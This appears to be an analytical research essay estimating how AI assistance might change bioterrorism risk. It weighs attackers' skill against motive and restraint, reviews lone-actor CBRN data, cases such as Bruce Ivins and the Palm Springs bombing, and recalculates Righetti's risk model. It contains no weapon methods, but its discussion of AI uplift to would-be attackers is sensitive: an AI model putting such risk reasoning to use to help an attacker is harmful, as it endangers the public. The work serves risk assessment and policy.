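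Estimates of how many people already have the skill vary widely. Karnofsky cites congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public, and adds that others might put the number lower. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* counts only a few hundred virologists from top programmes, says they have not been inclined to start a pandemic, and warns that language models could spread their skills to hundreds of millions of people. Starting from a few hundred rather than 30,000 makes the increase look much larger, partly because it leaves out most of the people who could already do the work.

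The novice in this argument also has much more resources than many violent loners. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes someone with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no deep relevant expertise. His earlier paper suggests $50,000 and six months. Transformer describes the average American mass shooter as a lone man in his mid-30s without particular expertise or access to resources.

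In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further than Karnofsky. He suggests that people who are able to release a plague may be less likely than others to want to. Someone with that ability probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation by giving the loner the abilities of a trained virologist.

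Suppose that in an invented country of 100 million adults, 10,000 have the skill to make a weapon and 1,000 want to kill indiscriminately. If skill and intent were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.1. If people with the intent were only a fifth as likely as others to have the skill, it would be 0.02. Suppose AI then gives the skill to a tenth of all adults, whatever their intentions. The expected number with both becomes 100 in either case. This negative correlation makes the proportional increase larger (5,000-fold instead of 1,000-fold) but does not affect the final number, which depends on how many people have the intent and whether AI helps them as much as it helps everybody else.

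Many known terrorists are graduates, which might seem to contradict Amodei. He replies that if an attack requires high ability, the people who succeed at it will have high ability, even if most people with a motive do not. This is a reasonable reading of Bergen and Pandey's sample, which they drew from five major attacks. Amodei predicts that if AI removed the need for ability, many less able people who want to kill would start to do so, as they already do in school shootings. But someone with a gun can carry out a school shooting in an afternoon, so these shootings may be a poor guide to who would begin a project lasting months.

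### Supporters, territory and conscience

Someone who acts alone may have no supporters or territory to lose but still care about a movement. Righetti counts as lone actors people who share a terrorist organisation's ideology without taking its orders, such as Omar Mateen, the Orlando nightclub gunman. A man who kills for the Islamic State may not want to start an epidemic among Muslims, even though no commander can forbid it.

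Moral limits bind individuals as well as groups, and they are probably the main reason so few people attempt mass murder. David Manheim, who founded a research organisation concerned with humanity's long-term survival, told Transformer that most people are busy and don't want to do terrorism.

The argument applies less clearly to cults than to loners. Aum Shinrikyo had followers and a fortune to lose, and it attacked anyway. Its followers sought the approval of their leader, Shoko Asahara, so he had less reason than most leaders to worry about what they thought. Aum's doctrine and Asahara's authority freed the group from restraint, but such doctrine and authority are uncommon even among cults.

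Some evidence suggests that individuals attempt attacks that organisations on the same side do not. The Jamestown Foundation's *Emerging Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Threats From Europe's Garage Extremists* finds that far-right CBRN terrorism has mostly been the work of lone actors, with no group coordinating or directing it. Far-right groups may have held back out of caution. But the far right may also have few organisations big enough to run a weapons project, in which case the pattern is only weak evidence of restraint.

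### What lone actors have chosen

*An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014) compared lone actors and small independent cells with formal terrorist organisations. The lone actors and cells had engaged in fewer CBRN plots and attacks, and theirs were cruder and smaller. They also tended to have narrow or personal motives rather than the collective religious or nationalist causes that drive larger organisations.

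START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, an account of a talk by Pinson at the Maryland research consortium, reports that lone actors and independent cells made up 14% of the perpetrators in 458 cases between 1990 and 2011. About 51% of their cases ended in an attack, compared with 42% for formal organisations. Pinson said these actors "hardly demonstrate the behavior of the super-empowered individual of our nightmares".

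The gap between 51% and 42% doesn't show that loners are more capable. If 14% means about 64 cases, a nine-percentage-point difference could easily be chance, and simple plots are easier to finish. In a later version of the consortium's data, which Righetti uses, individuals did worse than everyone else on a different measure. They obtained a CBRN weapon in 21 of 82 attempts (26%), compared with 242 of 499 (48%) for everyone else.

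Ackerman and Pinson's most important finding for AI is that lone actors seem largely to fit their CBRN ambitions to their capabilities. The finding is consistent with two explanations. Lone actors may have chosen crude plots because they knew their limits, in which case some might choose bigger ones once AI raised those limits. Or a small attack may have given them what they wanted, such as revenge on a particular person, and AI would then change much less. A year earlier, *Gauging the Threat* (Ackerman and Pinson 2013) had suggested that the biggest threat could come from lone actors as technology made CBRN agents easier to acquire.

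Righetti thinks most terrorists are not trying to kill as many people as they can, and data from the Global Terrorism Database give this some support. Only about 11% of the attacks it records in the United States and 25% of those in Europe killed anyone. Some of the nonlethal attacks were failed attempts at murder, but many attackers presumably wanted to damage property or frighten people. Those who do want to kill have easy methods available. On New Year's Day 2025, for example, an Islamic State supporter killed 14 people in New Orleans with a truck, as Bergen notes in CTC Sentinel.

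Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that violent people may not want to use biological weapons even when they can. An infectious agent could well infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't satisfy military fantasies. Amodei also observes that murderers follow fashions. Serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and often copied one another, while mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, although no new technology explains the change.

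If imitation has that much influence, biological attacks could stay rare for years after AI made them easier, then become more frequent after one notorious attack. A quiet period would therefore be weak evidence that the danger was small. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he worries about the risk adding up over a few years and across millions of people.

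### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

Bruce Ivins is the usual example of someone who had both the skill and a willingness to kill. He had worked for more than 25 years at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, where he helped develop anthrax vaccines. The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. Ivins took his own life in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, holding him solely responsible. A year later, a National Research Council committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

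Even if Ivins sent the anthrax letters, as the FBI concluded, he may not have wanted mass death. Some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, and others named the disease, which gave the recipients a chance to get treatment. Investigators suggested that he wanted to revive support for the vaccine programme he had spent much of his career on. That would have required frightening the public, but not killing many people.

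Amodei writes that Ivins, Aum Shinrikyo and the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, did not use contagious agents because they lacked the ability to make or obtain them. For Ivins, at least, a lack of desire explains this just as well. If so, he was a skilled person whose aims limited the harm he did, and a better AI adviser would have made little difference to him.

Ivins had the skill, and Mateen apparently wanted to kill as many people as he could. Karnofsky and Amodei worry about someone with both, and neither attack shows what such a person would have done.

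### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old Californian, blew up his car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. He killed himself and injured four other people. No patients were in the clinic that day, and its stored embryos survived. Bartkus had argued in writings and recordings that nobody consents to being born and that life should end. The FBI called the bombing an intentional act of terrorism and said he had "nihilistic ideations".

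Bartkus's motive closely matches the one in the skill-and-intent argument. Someone who thinks death is good for everyone has no constituency to protect, and retaliation would not frighten a man who expected to die in the attack. According to the federal complaint against an alleged accomplice, records from an AI chat application showed that Bartkus had researched explosives.

Yet his actions were much more limited than his beliefs. He chose a conventional bomb and a target that symbolised what he hated, and nobody else died. He may have considered something larger and thought it beyond him, but nothing made public about the case suggests that he tried to make a biological or chemical weapon. As in the Delhi case, the chat records can't show uplift.

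Prosecutors alleged that Daniel Park, a Washington state man who shared Bartkus's views, sent him explosive materials and stayed at his house for about two weeks that winter. Park died in custody in June 2025, before a trial. If the allegation is true, a chatbot did not remove Bartkus's need for another person, who could have given him away. The internet probably helped him more than the chatbot did, by putting him in touch with someone who agreed with him.

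### Nihilistic violent extremists

In 2025 the FBI and federal prosecutors began to use the label "nihilistic violent extremist" for people who commit crimes in pursuit of political, social or religious goals that come mainly from hatred of society and a wish to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos and destruction. The label suits people who borrow from several ideologies without firmly believing in any of them. An early case was that of Nikita Casap, a Wisconsin teenager whom investigators accused of killing his mother and stepfather to finance a plot against President Trump.

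The number of such attackers is very uncertain. In 2025 the FBI said it had more than 250 investigations connected with 764, an online network whose members blackmail children into harming themselves and producing sexual images. That September its director, Kash Patel, told the Senate that the bureau had about 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations, a large share of which concerned nihilistic violent extremists.

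Those figures are a poor measure of how many people want mass death. Members of 764 do terrible harm, but mostly to one child at a time, and that cruelty does not imply a wish to kill thousands of strangers. One investigation may also involve several people, or end without a charge. Because the label is new, part of any growth may come from agents applying it to people they would previously have classified differently. The figures also leave out anyone the bureau has not noticed.

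The category is still relevant because hatred of society removes some of the reasons a terrorist might have for sparing people. A nationalist wants his nation to survive and a jihadist wants Muslims to survive, but a person who wants society to collapse has less reason to object to a weapon that spreads out of control. If even 1% of 1,000 such people seriously wanted mass death, that would be ten people, and the danger they posed would depend on what they could do.

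### Whom AI helps most

The claim that AI helps the unskilled most can mean that a novice gains more than an expert, or that most of the people who gain are novices. Righetti's scenario of AI coaching shows the difference. In it, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory rises from 20% to 40% among about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, and from 1% to 11% among 20 million science graduates.

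AI therefore raises a biologist's chance of being capable by 20 percentage points and a graduate's by only ten. But on these assumptions it would add about 30,000 capable biologists and two million capable graduates, before allowing for practical obstacles and the police. The skill-and-intent argument depends only on these totals, so it could be right even if AI helped each expert more than it helped each novice.

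Amodei is more confident about what models can already do. He writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested its models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He also thinks models without safeguards are probably close to being able to guide someone with a degree in a science other than biology through the whole process. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives a lower estimate for novices using models from about the same time, though Amodei may be right about today's models.

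In other tests, people with training have benefited more. Transformer describes evaluations in which experts sought biological help from Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, both since replaced by newer models. The results suggested that models generally speed up experts' research. The models tended to confuse novices by flattering them, leaving out detail and showing poor strategic judgement. Most of the biosecurity specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. One of its examples is a disgruntled postdoctoral virologist, who with AI would be more likely to succeed than an untrained person with the same intentions.

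Righetti also assumes that, per head, biologists are more likely than other graduates to try to make a virus. This is compatible with Amodei's negative correlation, which concerns the wish to kill large numbers of people rather than the choice of a particular weapon. A virologist may be less likely than average to want mass murder, but if he does want it, he will think of using a virus much sooner than a car mechanic would. AI could narrow that difference too, by making a virus seem possible to people who would never have thought of using one.

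### Patience and discipline

People who want mass death may still be unable to carry out months of careful work. Amodei concedes that most disturbed individuals may lack the patience even with an AI guiding them, but he argues that ideologically motivated terrorists often have it, citing the September 11 hijackers. The hijackers, however, belonged to al-Qaeda. Such an organisation can supply patience, but it also has to think about supporters and retaliation, which loners do not.

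Research on lone actors suggests that many are careless. Righetti cites three studies, which evidently counted different kinds of leak. In the first, 21% of lone actors shared some details of a planned attack with others, in the second, 26% revealed specific intentions, and in the third, 76% leaked something. Even the lowest figure is high for people who need secrecy, although telling a friend about an attack stops it only if the friend reports it.

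Yet lone actors often go undetected for a long time. In another study that Righetti cites, they went an average of 1,900 days between their first preparation and their arrest, compared with 370 days for members of groups. About 80% of the lone actors went more than a year. They may have done little in that time, so these figures are better evidence that lone actors are difficult to find than that they work hard.

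A few people have combined violent intent with discipline. Kaczynski made bombs for nearly 20 years before the FBI caught him. Ivins had a long history of psychiatric problems and still kept a demanding job and his access to anthrax. Amodei's picture of the stable expert and the disorganised loner is probably right on average, but both men were exceptions, and one such person is enough to carry out an attack.

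AI can break a project into steps, remember what the user did last week and suggest what went wrong. It can also take over much of the reading, planning and analysis, so the user needs less patience. Amodei compares this to technical support that continues for weeks or months. But the user still has to do the physical work day after day, and a model cannot stop him from boasting about it online. Nobody has tested how well unstable or violent people follow long technical guidance. Few of Hong and colleagues' volunteers finished the main series of tasks, even though they had a laboratory, a schedule and nothing to hide.

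AI might also produce capable attackers who are less careful. Righetti reasons that people who succeed at difficult laboratory work are probably unusually able or determined, so he gives them a better chance of overcoming the practical obstacles as well. That inference would be weaker for someone whom a model had led through the laboratory work step by step, and it would weaken further as AI replaced more of the discipline the work requires. Such a person might get an expert's results and still tell his brother about the plan, lose interest or alarm a neighbour.

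Impatience reduces the danger but does not remove it. In the invented country, AI left 100 people with both the skill and the intent. If only 8% of them would work for a year, which is Righetti's central estimate for would-be attackers, eight people remain. That is 80 times the 0.1 who had both before AI, even if all of that earlier group would have kept going. For impatience to cancel the effect of AI, 999 out of every 1,000 people would have to give up.

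AI is unlikely to give the skill to a tenth of all adults soon. The more immediate danger comes from people who already have part of what they need and have no supporters to lose, such as a trained biologist with a grievance or a small cult with a few science graduates. Known cases are too few to show whether the world contains five such people or five hundred.

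## What the sorting implies for estimates of risk

No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic that killed thousands of people, but that record could reflect few attempts, a low chance of success per attempt, or both. Suppose that in one country ten people try in a decade, each with a 1% chance of success, and in another only one person tries, with a 10% chance. The expected number of successes is 0.1 per decade in both countries, and each has about a 90% chance of having none. If AI raises everyone's chance to 20%, the expected number rises to two per decade in the first country and 0.2 in the second.

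The first country was safe because its attackers were incompetent, and the second mostly because hardly anyone there wanted to attack. Anyone who estimates the risk with AI has to decide how much each kind of restraint contributed to past safety, and they can't determine that from the number of successful attacks.

### What a quiet record can rule out

A long run of quiet years sets an upper limit on the risk. If the chance of such an epidemic had been 10% a year, the probability of 30 years without one would have been about 4%, so a risk that high is hard to believe. The record is much weaker evidence about lower rates. Righetti puts the present risk from lone actors and very small groups at 0.15% a year, and the risk in his main AI scenario at 1.05%. The probability of 30 quiet years is 96% at the lower rate and 73% at the higher. Future quiet years will be just as uninformative, since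 it would take more than 300 of them to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They propose a remedy drawn from insurance. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened, including a radiological bomb in Atlanta. Under the proposal, one group would write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, a separate group would estimate their probabilities and losses, and the exercise would be repeated regularly. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to correct undue alarm as well as complacency, because spelling out a scenario can reveal how implausible it is. For terrorism, though, the second group would still need a source for the attempt rate.

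Where data is lacking, estimates usually rely on expert judgement, which has been wrong before. In a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar, which Righetti mentions, experts estimated a 50% chance of a CBRN attack within five years. Al-Qaeda in Iraq's chlorine bombs would qualify under a loose definition, but nothing in those years came close to a catastrophe. One miss is weak evidence against the experts, because a 50% forecast should fail half the time. But 50% in five years is about 13% a year, and at that rate the chance of going 20 years without a major attack is only 6%. The experts may have given too much weight to al-Qaeda's evident interest in these weapons and too little to the obstacles it faced.

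A shared method doesn't guarantee agreement. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn in 2006 and John Mueller in 2009 used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions.

### Attempts that nobody recorded

The invented countries have complete lists of attempts, which no real country has. Righetti points out that American police have no general duty to report an ideologically motivated crime to the FBI if they have dealt with it locally, and that they may choose not to publicise it. If the specialists he spoke to are right about how many Americans intend to use ricin each year, public cases account for only about 3% of those people.

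Successful attacks are much harder to hide than failed ones. An attacker might pass off an epidemic as natural, but could hardly do the same with a mass poisoning. Most hidden attempts are therefore failures, and finding more of them would suggest that more people are willing to attack and fewer are able to.

Suppose a country has recorded two attempts, both failures. That record is compatible with almost any chance of success. If there were really 60 attempts and all failed, the chance per attempt was probably below 5%, and willing people were 30 times as common as anyone had thought. If AI then raised the chance to 20%, the expected number of successes would be 12 from 60 attempts, compared with 0.4 from two.

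The example assumes that the hidden attempts failed for technical reasons. If the police stopped most of them, better scientific advice would help future attackers less. Many people may also have considered an attack and never started, and even a complete record of attempts would not include them.

### How Righetti builds his estimate

Righetti's six-factor model covers only lone actors and very small groups, so the fear of losing supporters or territory has almost no effect on its results. He estimates most of the factors separately for biologists with doctorates, science graduates and everyone else.

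He first estimates how many people have the education and the money. For biologists, he takes about 2,600 new American doctorates a year, multiplies by 16 to include earlier years, keeps the 60% who could afford the equipment, and multiplies by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. That gives a little under 100,000 people, which he raises to 150,000 after looking at private estimates.

The next factor is the share of people who could make a virus in a working laboratory. In an earlier study, 12 experts gave highly skilled people a 55–75% chance of success and novices 0–5%. Answers to a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, combined with its estimates of persistence, imply about 11% for biologists and 1% for science graduates. Righetti chooses 20% and 1%.

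He then estimates how many of these people would also get past the practical obstacles and the police. His comparisons include plots against American presidents, of which about 6% injured the target, and large heists, of which 78% succeeded. His tables use success rates of 67% for biologists and 26% for everyone else.

The fourth factor is the attempt rate, which he defines as the share of people who would put at least a month of serious effort into such a weapon in a given year.

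Righetti estimates that a virus released by a capable person has about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic. He multiplies a 40% chance that known viruses include a suitable one, a 50% chance that the attacker chooses it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. This gives 16%, which he rounds up.

The last factor is the number of deaths. He uses 2.5 million, based on natural epidemics. A few enormous outbreaks dominate the averages in that literature. Most of the estimates he compares fall between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but they drop to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

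### Where the attempt rate comes from

The motive restraints enter the model through the attempt rate, the input with the weakest evidence. Righetti estimates this rate in four ways, each time as attempts per million people per year.

One source is the record of CBRN cases. He finds 13 cases since 1993 in which individuals sought a biological agent other than a toxin, and assumes that about half of them had a degree. With about 21 million science graduates over 30 years, that is roughly 0.01 per million graduates per year. These people did not necessarily want to cause an epidemic, but he thinks the cases missing from the record roughly offset that.

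His second comparison is with other kinds of violence. He judges epidemic terrorists to be at least ten times rarer than mass shooters, serial killers or airline pilots who crash their planes deliberately. He thinks the closest match is plots to kill American presidents, of which 32 are known since the Second World War. His main table converts these into about 0.1 per million, but his appendix gives one plot per 400 million people per year, which is 0.0025 per million. The appendix figure looks right, because about 175 million adults over nearly 80 years make 14 billion person-years, or about one plot for every 430 million person-years.

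He also makes an estimate based on people's beliefs. Using the relative size of online communities, he estimates that about 450,000 Americans hold views that could be used to justify an epidemic, such as a hatred of humanity. He then uses the behaviour of jihadists, the far right and environmental activists to estimate how many would support violence and how many of those would act. This gives roughly one attempt per decade in the United States. He regards it as a lower bound because some attackers have no ideology, but online communities also attract people who are joking, which could make the estimate too high.

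The fourth source is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records. Their answers centre on about 0.1 per million for non-specialists and 10 per million for biologists. Two people's answers imply one in a thousand. Righetti finds that figure absurd and treats the survey as an upper bound.

He chooses 0.03 per million for science graduates, 0.3 for biologists and 0.01 for everyone else. With the assassination figure corrected, the comparisons based on recorded events support a rate of 0.01 or less for science graduates, so his 0.03 relies heavily on unrecorded attempts. That rate implies about 18 attempts by science graduates worldwide over 30 years. Rose Hadshar's review of past cases for him found about two graduates who might plausibly have pursued an epidemic weapon. That leaves about 16 missing cases, which are quite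 possible given what specialists say about ricin but remain an assumption.

### The AI scenario, recalculated

Righetti estimates that, in the main scenario, AI coaching raises the number of people capable of making and releasing a virus from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%. The table below gives his central values, and the last two rows are calculated from them.

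| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Others with enough money |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20%, with AI 40% | 1%, with AI 11% | 0.1%, with AI 1% |
| Would also get past practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03, with AI 0.06 | 0.01, with AI 0.02 |
| Capable people | 20,100, with AI 40,200 | 52,000, with AI 572,000 | 52,000, with AI 520,000 |
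| Attempts by capable people, per century | 0.6, with AI 1.2 | 0.16, with AI 3.4 | 0.05, with AI 1.0 |

The last row adds up to about 0.8 attempts per century without AI and 5.7 with it. A fifth of those would cause an epidemic, so the annual risk is about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it.

Righetti assumes that AI would increase motivation, doubling the attempt rate for everyone except the biologists. Without that doubling, the annual risk with AI would be about 0.7%. Nearly half of the increase therefore comes from his judgement that more people would try, and the rest from more people being able to succeed.

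The 1.1% and 0.7% are a recalculation, not figures that Righetti published. His own results differ slightly from a simple multiplication because they come from 100,000 simulations that draw each factor from a range. He uses the third row of his table as a success rate, although the table labels it as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". Using it as a failure rate would give about three million capable people in the AI scenario, not 981,000.

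The 26% is also in some doubt. His summary table has 33%, and his text mentions raising the figure to 50% for people who can master the laboratory work. Those values would put the annual risk with AI at about 1.4% and 2.0%.

The risk rises less than the number of capable people does because those who gain the ability from AI are less inclined than biologists to try to cause an epidemic. Biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI and a fifth of it with AI. If the science graduates and others who gained biologists' skills from AI also made attempts at the biologists' rate, the annual risk would be 6.8%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many of the newly capable people want an epidemic.

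### How far willingness could rise

Righetti has no data behind the doubling, and the same central values give very different results under other assumptions.

| Assumption about motive | Annual risk without AI | Annual risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only biologists ever try | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| Nobody's attempt rate changes | 0.16% | 0.7% |
| The rate doubles for non-specialists | 0.16% | 1.1% |
| Everyone's rate rises in proportion to laboratory success | 0.16% | 5.3% |

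All four rows assume the same technical help, but the highest risk with AI is 22 times the lowest. A laboratory trial could confirm all of the model's numbers about skill without narrowing that range.

The motive restraints cap this range. Better odds of success can only bring in people who already want an epidemic, so they can't raise the attempt rate above the share of people who would try if success were certain.

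The doubling is possible only if no more than half of the willing people already try. In the proportional case, the rate for science graduates would rise elevenfold, which is possible only if no more than one willing graduate in 11 now tries. That may be true of lone actors, who seem to fit their plans to their abilities. It is harder to believe of people who are attracted to mass death and care little whether a plan will work, because many of them would already be trying.

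The attempt rate also might not rise gradually. If people want fairly good odds of success before they start, as a cautious organisation might, the rate could stay flat through several generations of AI models and then jump. It could also rise because of news coverage or a notorious attack. Righetti says terrorism comes in waves, and cites a rise in jihadist attacks in the West from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. COVID-19 could have prompted a wave of biological terrorism, but a 2022 RAND study by John Parachini and Rohan Gunaratna found little sign that the pandemic made biological weapons more prominent in the thinking of the Islamic State or al-Qaeda.

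Skill and willingness also reinforce each other. When Righetti raises only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, the model predicts fewer than 10,000 deaths a year. Raising only their attempt rate, to one per million, gives fewer than 33,000, while raising both gives more than 100,000.

### What other forecasters thought

Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. They included Gary Ackerman, whose work suggests that lone actors have modest ambitions, and Kathleen Vogel, who has written about whether the biological threat is a "phantom menace". Each reviewer could change any factor in the model and then give a final judgement that disregarded the model entirely.

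The reviewers' median estimate of annual risk was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, somewhat below Righetti's figures. Among the experts alone, the median was 0.2% without AI and 0.6% with it. They thought AI would raise the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, a much smaller change than Righetti estimated. The forecasters put the attempt rate about three times as high as he did. So a reviewer could agree with his overall risk estimate but disagree about whether ability or willingness keeps the risk low.

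This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because there were only 11 reviewers and they had read a draft of his reasoning and numbers, which probably drew their answers towards his. Even after reading the same draft, some reviewers gave ranges for the same factor that did not overlap.

Respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, who had not seen his estimates, were much more pessimistic about motive than he was. Using their central attempt rates instead of his for biologists and science graduates gives about 4 expected epidemics per century without AI and 9 with it. AI would then only about double the risk, but from a much higher starting level, and most of the danger would come from biologists who already have the skill. If the respondents are right about motive, policy should focus on trained biologists at least as much as on novices with chatbots.

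A 4% annual risk is hard to reconcile with the past, but not impossible. The probability of 30 years without such an event would be about 30%, and the survey's rate implies that one or two biologists start work on an epidemic weapon every year. Intelligence agencies might know of such people, but very few appear in the public record. So Righetti had good reason to give the survey less weight, though his own lower rate is still a judgement.

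The institute's later survey linked a fivefold gain in laboratory success to only a doubling of outbreak risk. That result would make sense if novices are a small part of the danger, or if most people who gain the skill lack a motive to use it or are stopped by practical obstacles.

Righetti's headline figures also leave out information a decision-maker might want. They are medians, and his range for the AI scenario is lopsided, running from 0.15% to 12.75% a year, so the average could easily be more than twice the median. In his worse scenario, AI also helps people find more dangerous viruses. This doesn't change the number of capable people or anyone's motives, but it raises the expected toll from 14,000 deaths a year to 52,000.

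### Attempts, success and severity

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) uses a simpler model, published in August, which multiplies the attempt rate, the success rate and the severity of an attack to get the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. The paper is mainly about whether civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts increase that harm as AI improves.

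They judge that AI-assisted planning is likely to raise both the attempt rate and the success rate. They see greater severity as a realistic possibility, though the physical work that an attack still requires limits it. AI could also help groups cooperate, which might raise all three factors, but they have the least confidence in that because it has no precedent.

Their third pathway is the movement of skills out of war zones. They think this is likely to improve attackers' success but unlikely to make more people attack. Fighters learn how to use a weapon under real conditions, which is hard to learn from an AI model, and can teach others.

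The words "likely" and "unlikely" come from a British government scale that attaches percentages to them. Kempkey and colleagues warn that they judge only the direction of a change. A "likely" rise in the attempt rate could be 5% or 500%, so their model can't be used to check Righetti's doubling. Small increases can still compound, since a 50% rise in each of the three factors would more than triple the expected harm.

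The two models also treat motive differently. Kempkey and colleagues expect more attempts because AI expands the pool of people able to carry out an attack. In Righetti's model, a larger pool produces more attempts by capable people even if nobody becomes more willing, and any increase in willingness adds further attempts. Someone who combined the two models without noticing this difference could count the same people twice.

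Suppose a man has always wanted to cause an epidemic, and AI makes him competent to do it. If he would have tried and failed without AI, the success rate rises but the attempt rate does not. If he would have stayed at home because he expected to fail, both rates rise. The outcome with AI is the same in both cases, but only the first leaves evidence of his intentions beforehand.

The evidence on Mexican cartels shows how fast an attempt rate can rise. Cartels carried out five drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. The rise came from the spread of human skill, not from AI. The cartels also had good reason to want a better way of killing rivals and no strong reason to refrain, so the case shows what happens when a lack of capability is the only restraint. An armed group that feared infecting its own supporters might respond very differently if a virus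 became easier to make.

### The Belfer predictions and MI5's assessment

In October 2026, two publications considered AI-enabled terrorism without estimating how often it will happen. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* supposes that a major cyber, biological or chemical attack has already happened and examines which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could have contributed. One of its authors, Antonia Juelich, interviewed the former Boko Haram members. The paper describes two hypothetical attacks and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first real one may occur.

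These predictions can turn out wrong, which makes them an improvement on the vague warnings common in this field. They assume, though, that somebody wants to carry out such an attack. That assumption is reasonable for finding weaknesses in safeguards, but it doesn't help estimate how often people will attempt attacks. Testing the predictions properly would also require an attack. The scenarios would suit the exercise that Carpenter and colleagues propose, in which a separate group would then estimate how likely each one is.

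The other was the annual threat update given on 13 October by Ken McCallum, head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. He warned that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that he also said the outcome he feared had not yet occurred. This year MI5 set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which draws on AISI and other agencies.

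MI5 knows of plots that the public does not, so its concern deserves some weight. But a security service has reason to warn of a severe threat even when it thinks the probability is low. Egypt Independent's *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) reports that McCallum's warnings about AI covered hostile states as well as terrorists. He was more specific and less dramatic about what terrorists are doing now. *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (Adler, 2026) quotes him on terrorists trying to use AI for reconnaissance and better attack methods, including drones.

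That is close to the view of CSIS, which expects AI's effect on terrorism in general to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". This can be true even if the risk of an epidemic rises sevenfold. An event with a 1% annual chance would not appear in the statistics for most decades, while ordinary attacks would become slightly more frequent or more competent.

### What to measure

Righetti's ranges for science graduates without AI show where better evidence would help most. His upper value for the attempt rate is 100 times his lower one. The ratio is 40 for laboratory success, 7 for practical success, and 4 for both the number of people and the chance of an epidemic.

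If these uncertainties are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the high estimate of the annual risk from this group is about 675 times the low one. Knowing the chance of laboratory success exactly would cut that ratio to about 215, knowing the attempt rate exactly would cut it to about 100, and knowing both to 16.

The attempt rate is therefore the most valuable thing to measure, and governments are in the best position to measure it. They could publish yearly totals of the people they have investigated for seriously pursuing each kind of CBRN weapon, without naming anyone or describing methods. These totals would be larger than the number of public cases, so they would reveal a motive response much sooner. If a country knew of ten cases a year and the number rose to 20, chance alone would produce a count that high less than 1% of the time. With one public case every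 three years, a doubling would be hard to distinguish from chance even after a decade.

Those totals would need a consistent definition, such as Righetti's month of serious effort. Otherwise a rise might only mean that police looked harder or that AI companies passed on more tips. Companies that host models could help by counting users who persistently seek help with mass-casualty weapons, although many of those counted at first would be novelists, researchers and curious teenagers.

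A cheaper study could start with the 32 abandoned plots in the Maryland data. Researchers could use court records and interviews to find out how many plotters stopped because they couldn't make the weapon and how many because they feared the consequences or changed their minds. Even with a clear answer in every case, the estimated share who stopped for technical reasons would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, and plotters may misremember or lie about their reasons. But the study would provide direct evidence of how much past restraint was due to ability and how much to motive, which none of the risk models has.

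The next most useful measurement is a laboratory trial with current models, large enough to detect a doubling of the success rate. It should include people with some biological training as well as novices, since a small change in what trained people can do may matter more than a large change in what novices can do. Recording when participants give up would also help, because the estimates of persistence are based on very little evidence.

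Such a trial needs a clear account of which attacker it represents. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that developers often leave this vague, which makes their results hard to compare. Zhang proposes specifying six attributes before testing begins: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. All six describe what an attacker can do. A risk estimate also needs to account for what he wants, whose support he depends on and what he fears losing, because two attackers who match on all six attributes could respond to the same AI model in opposite ways.
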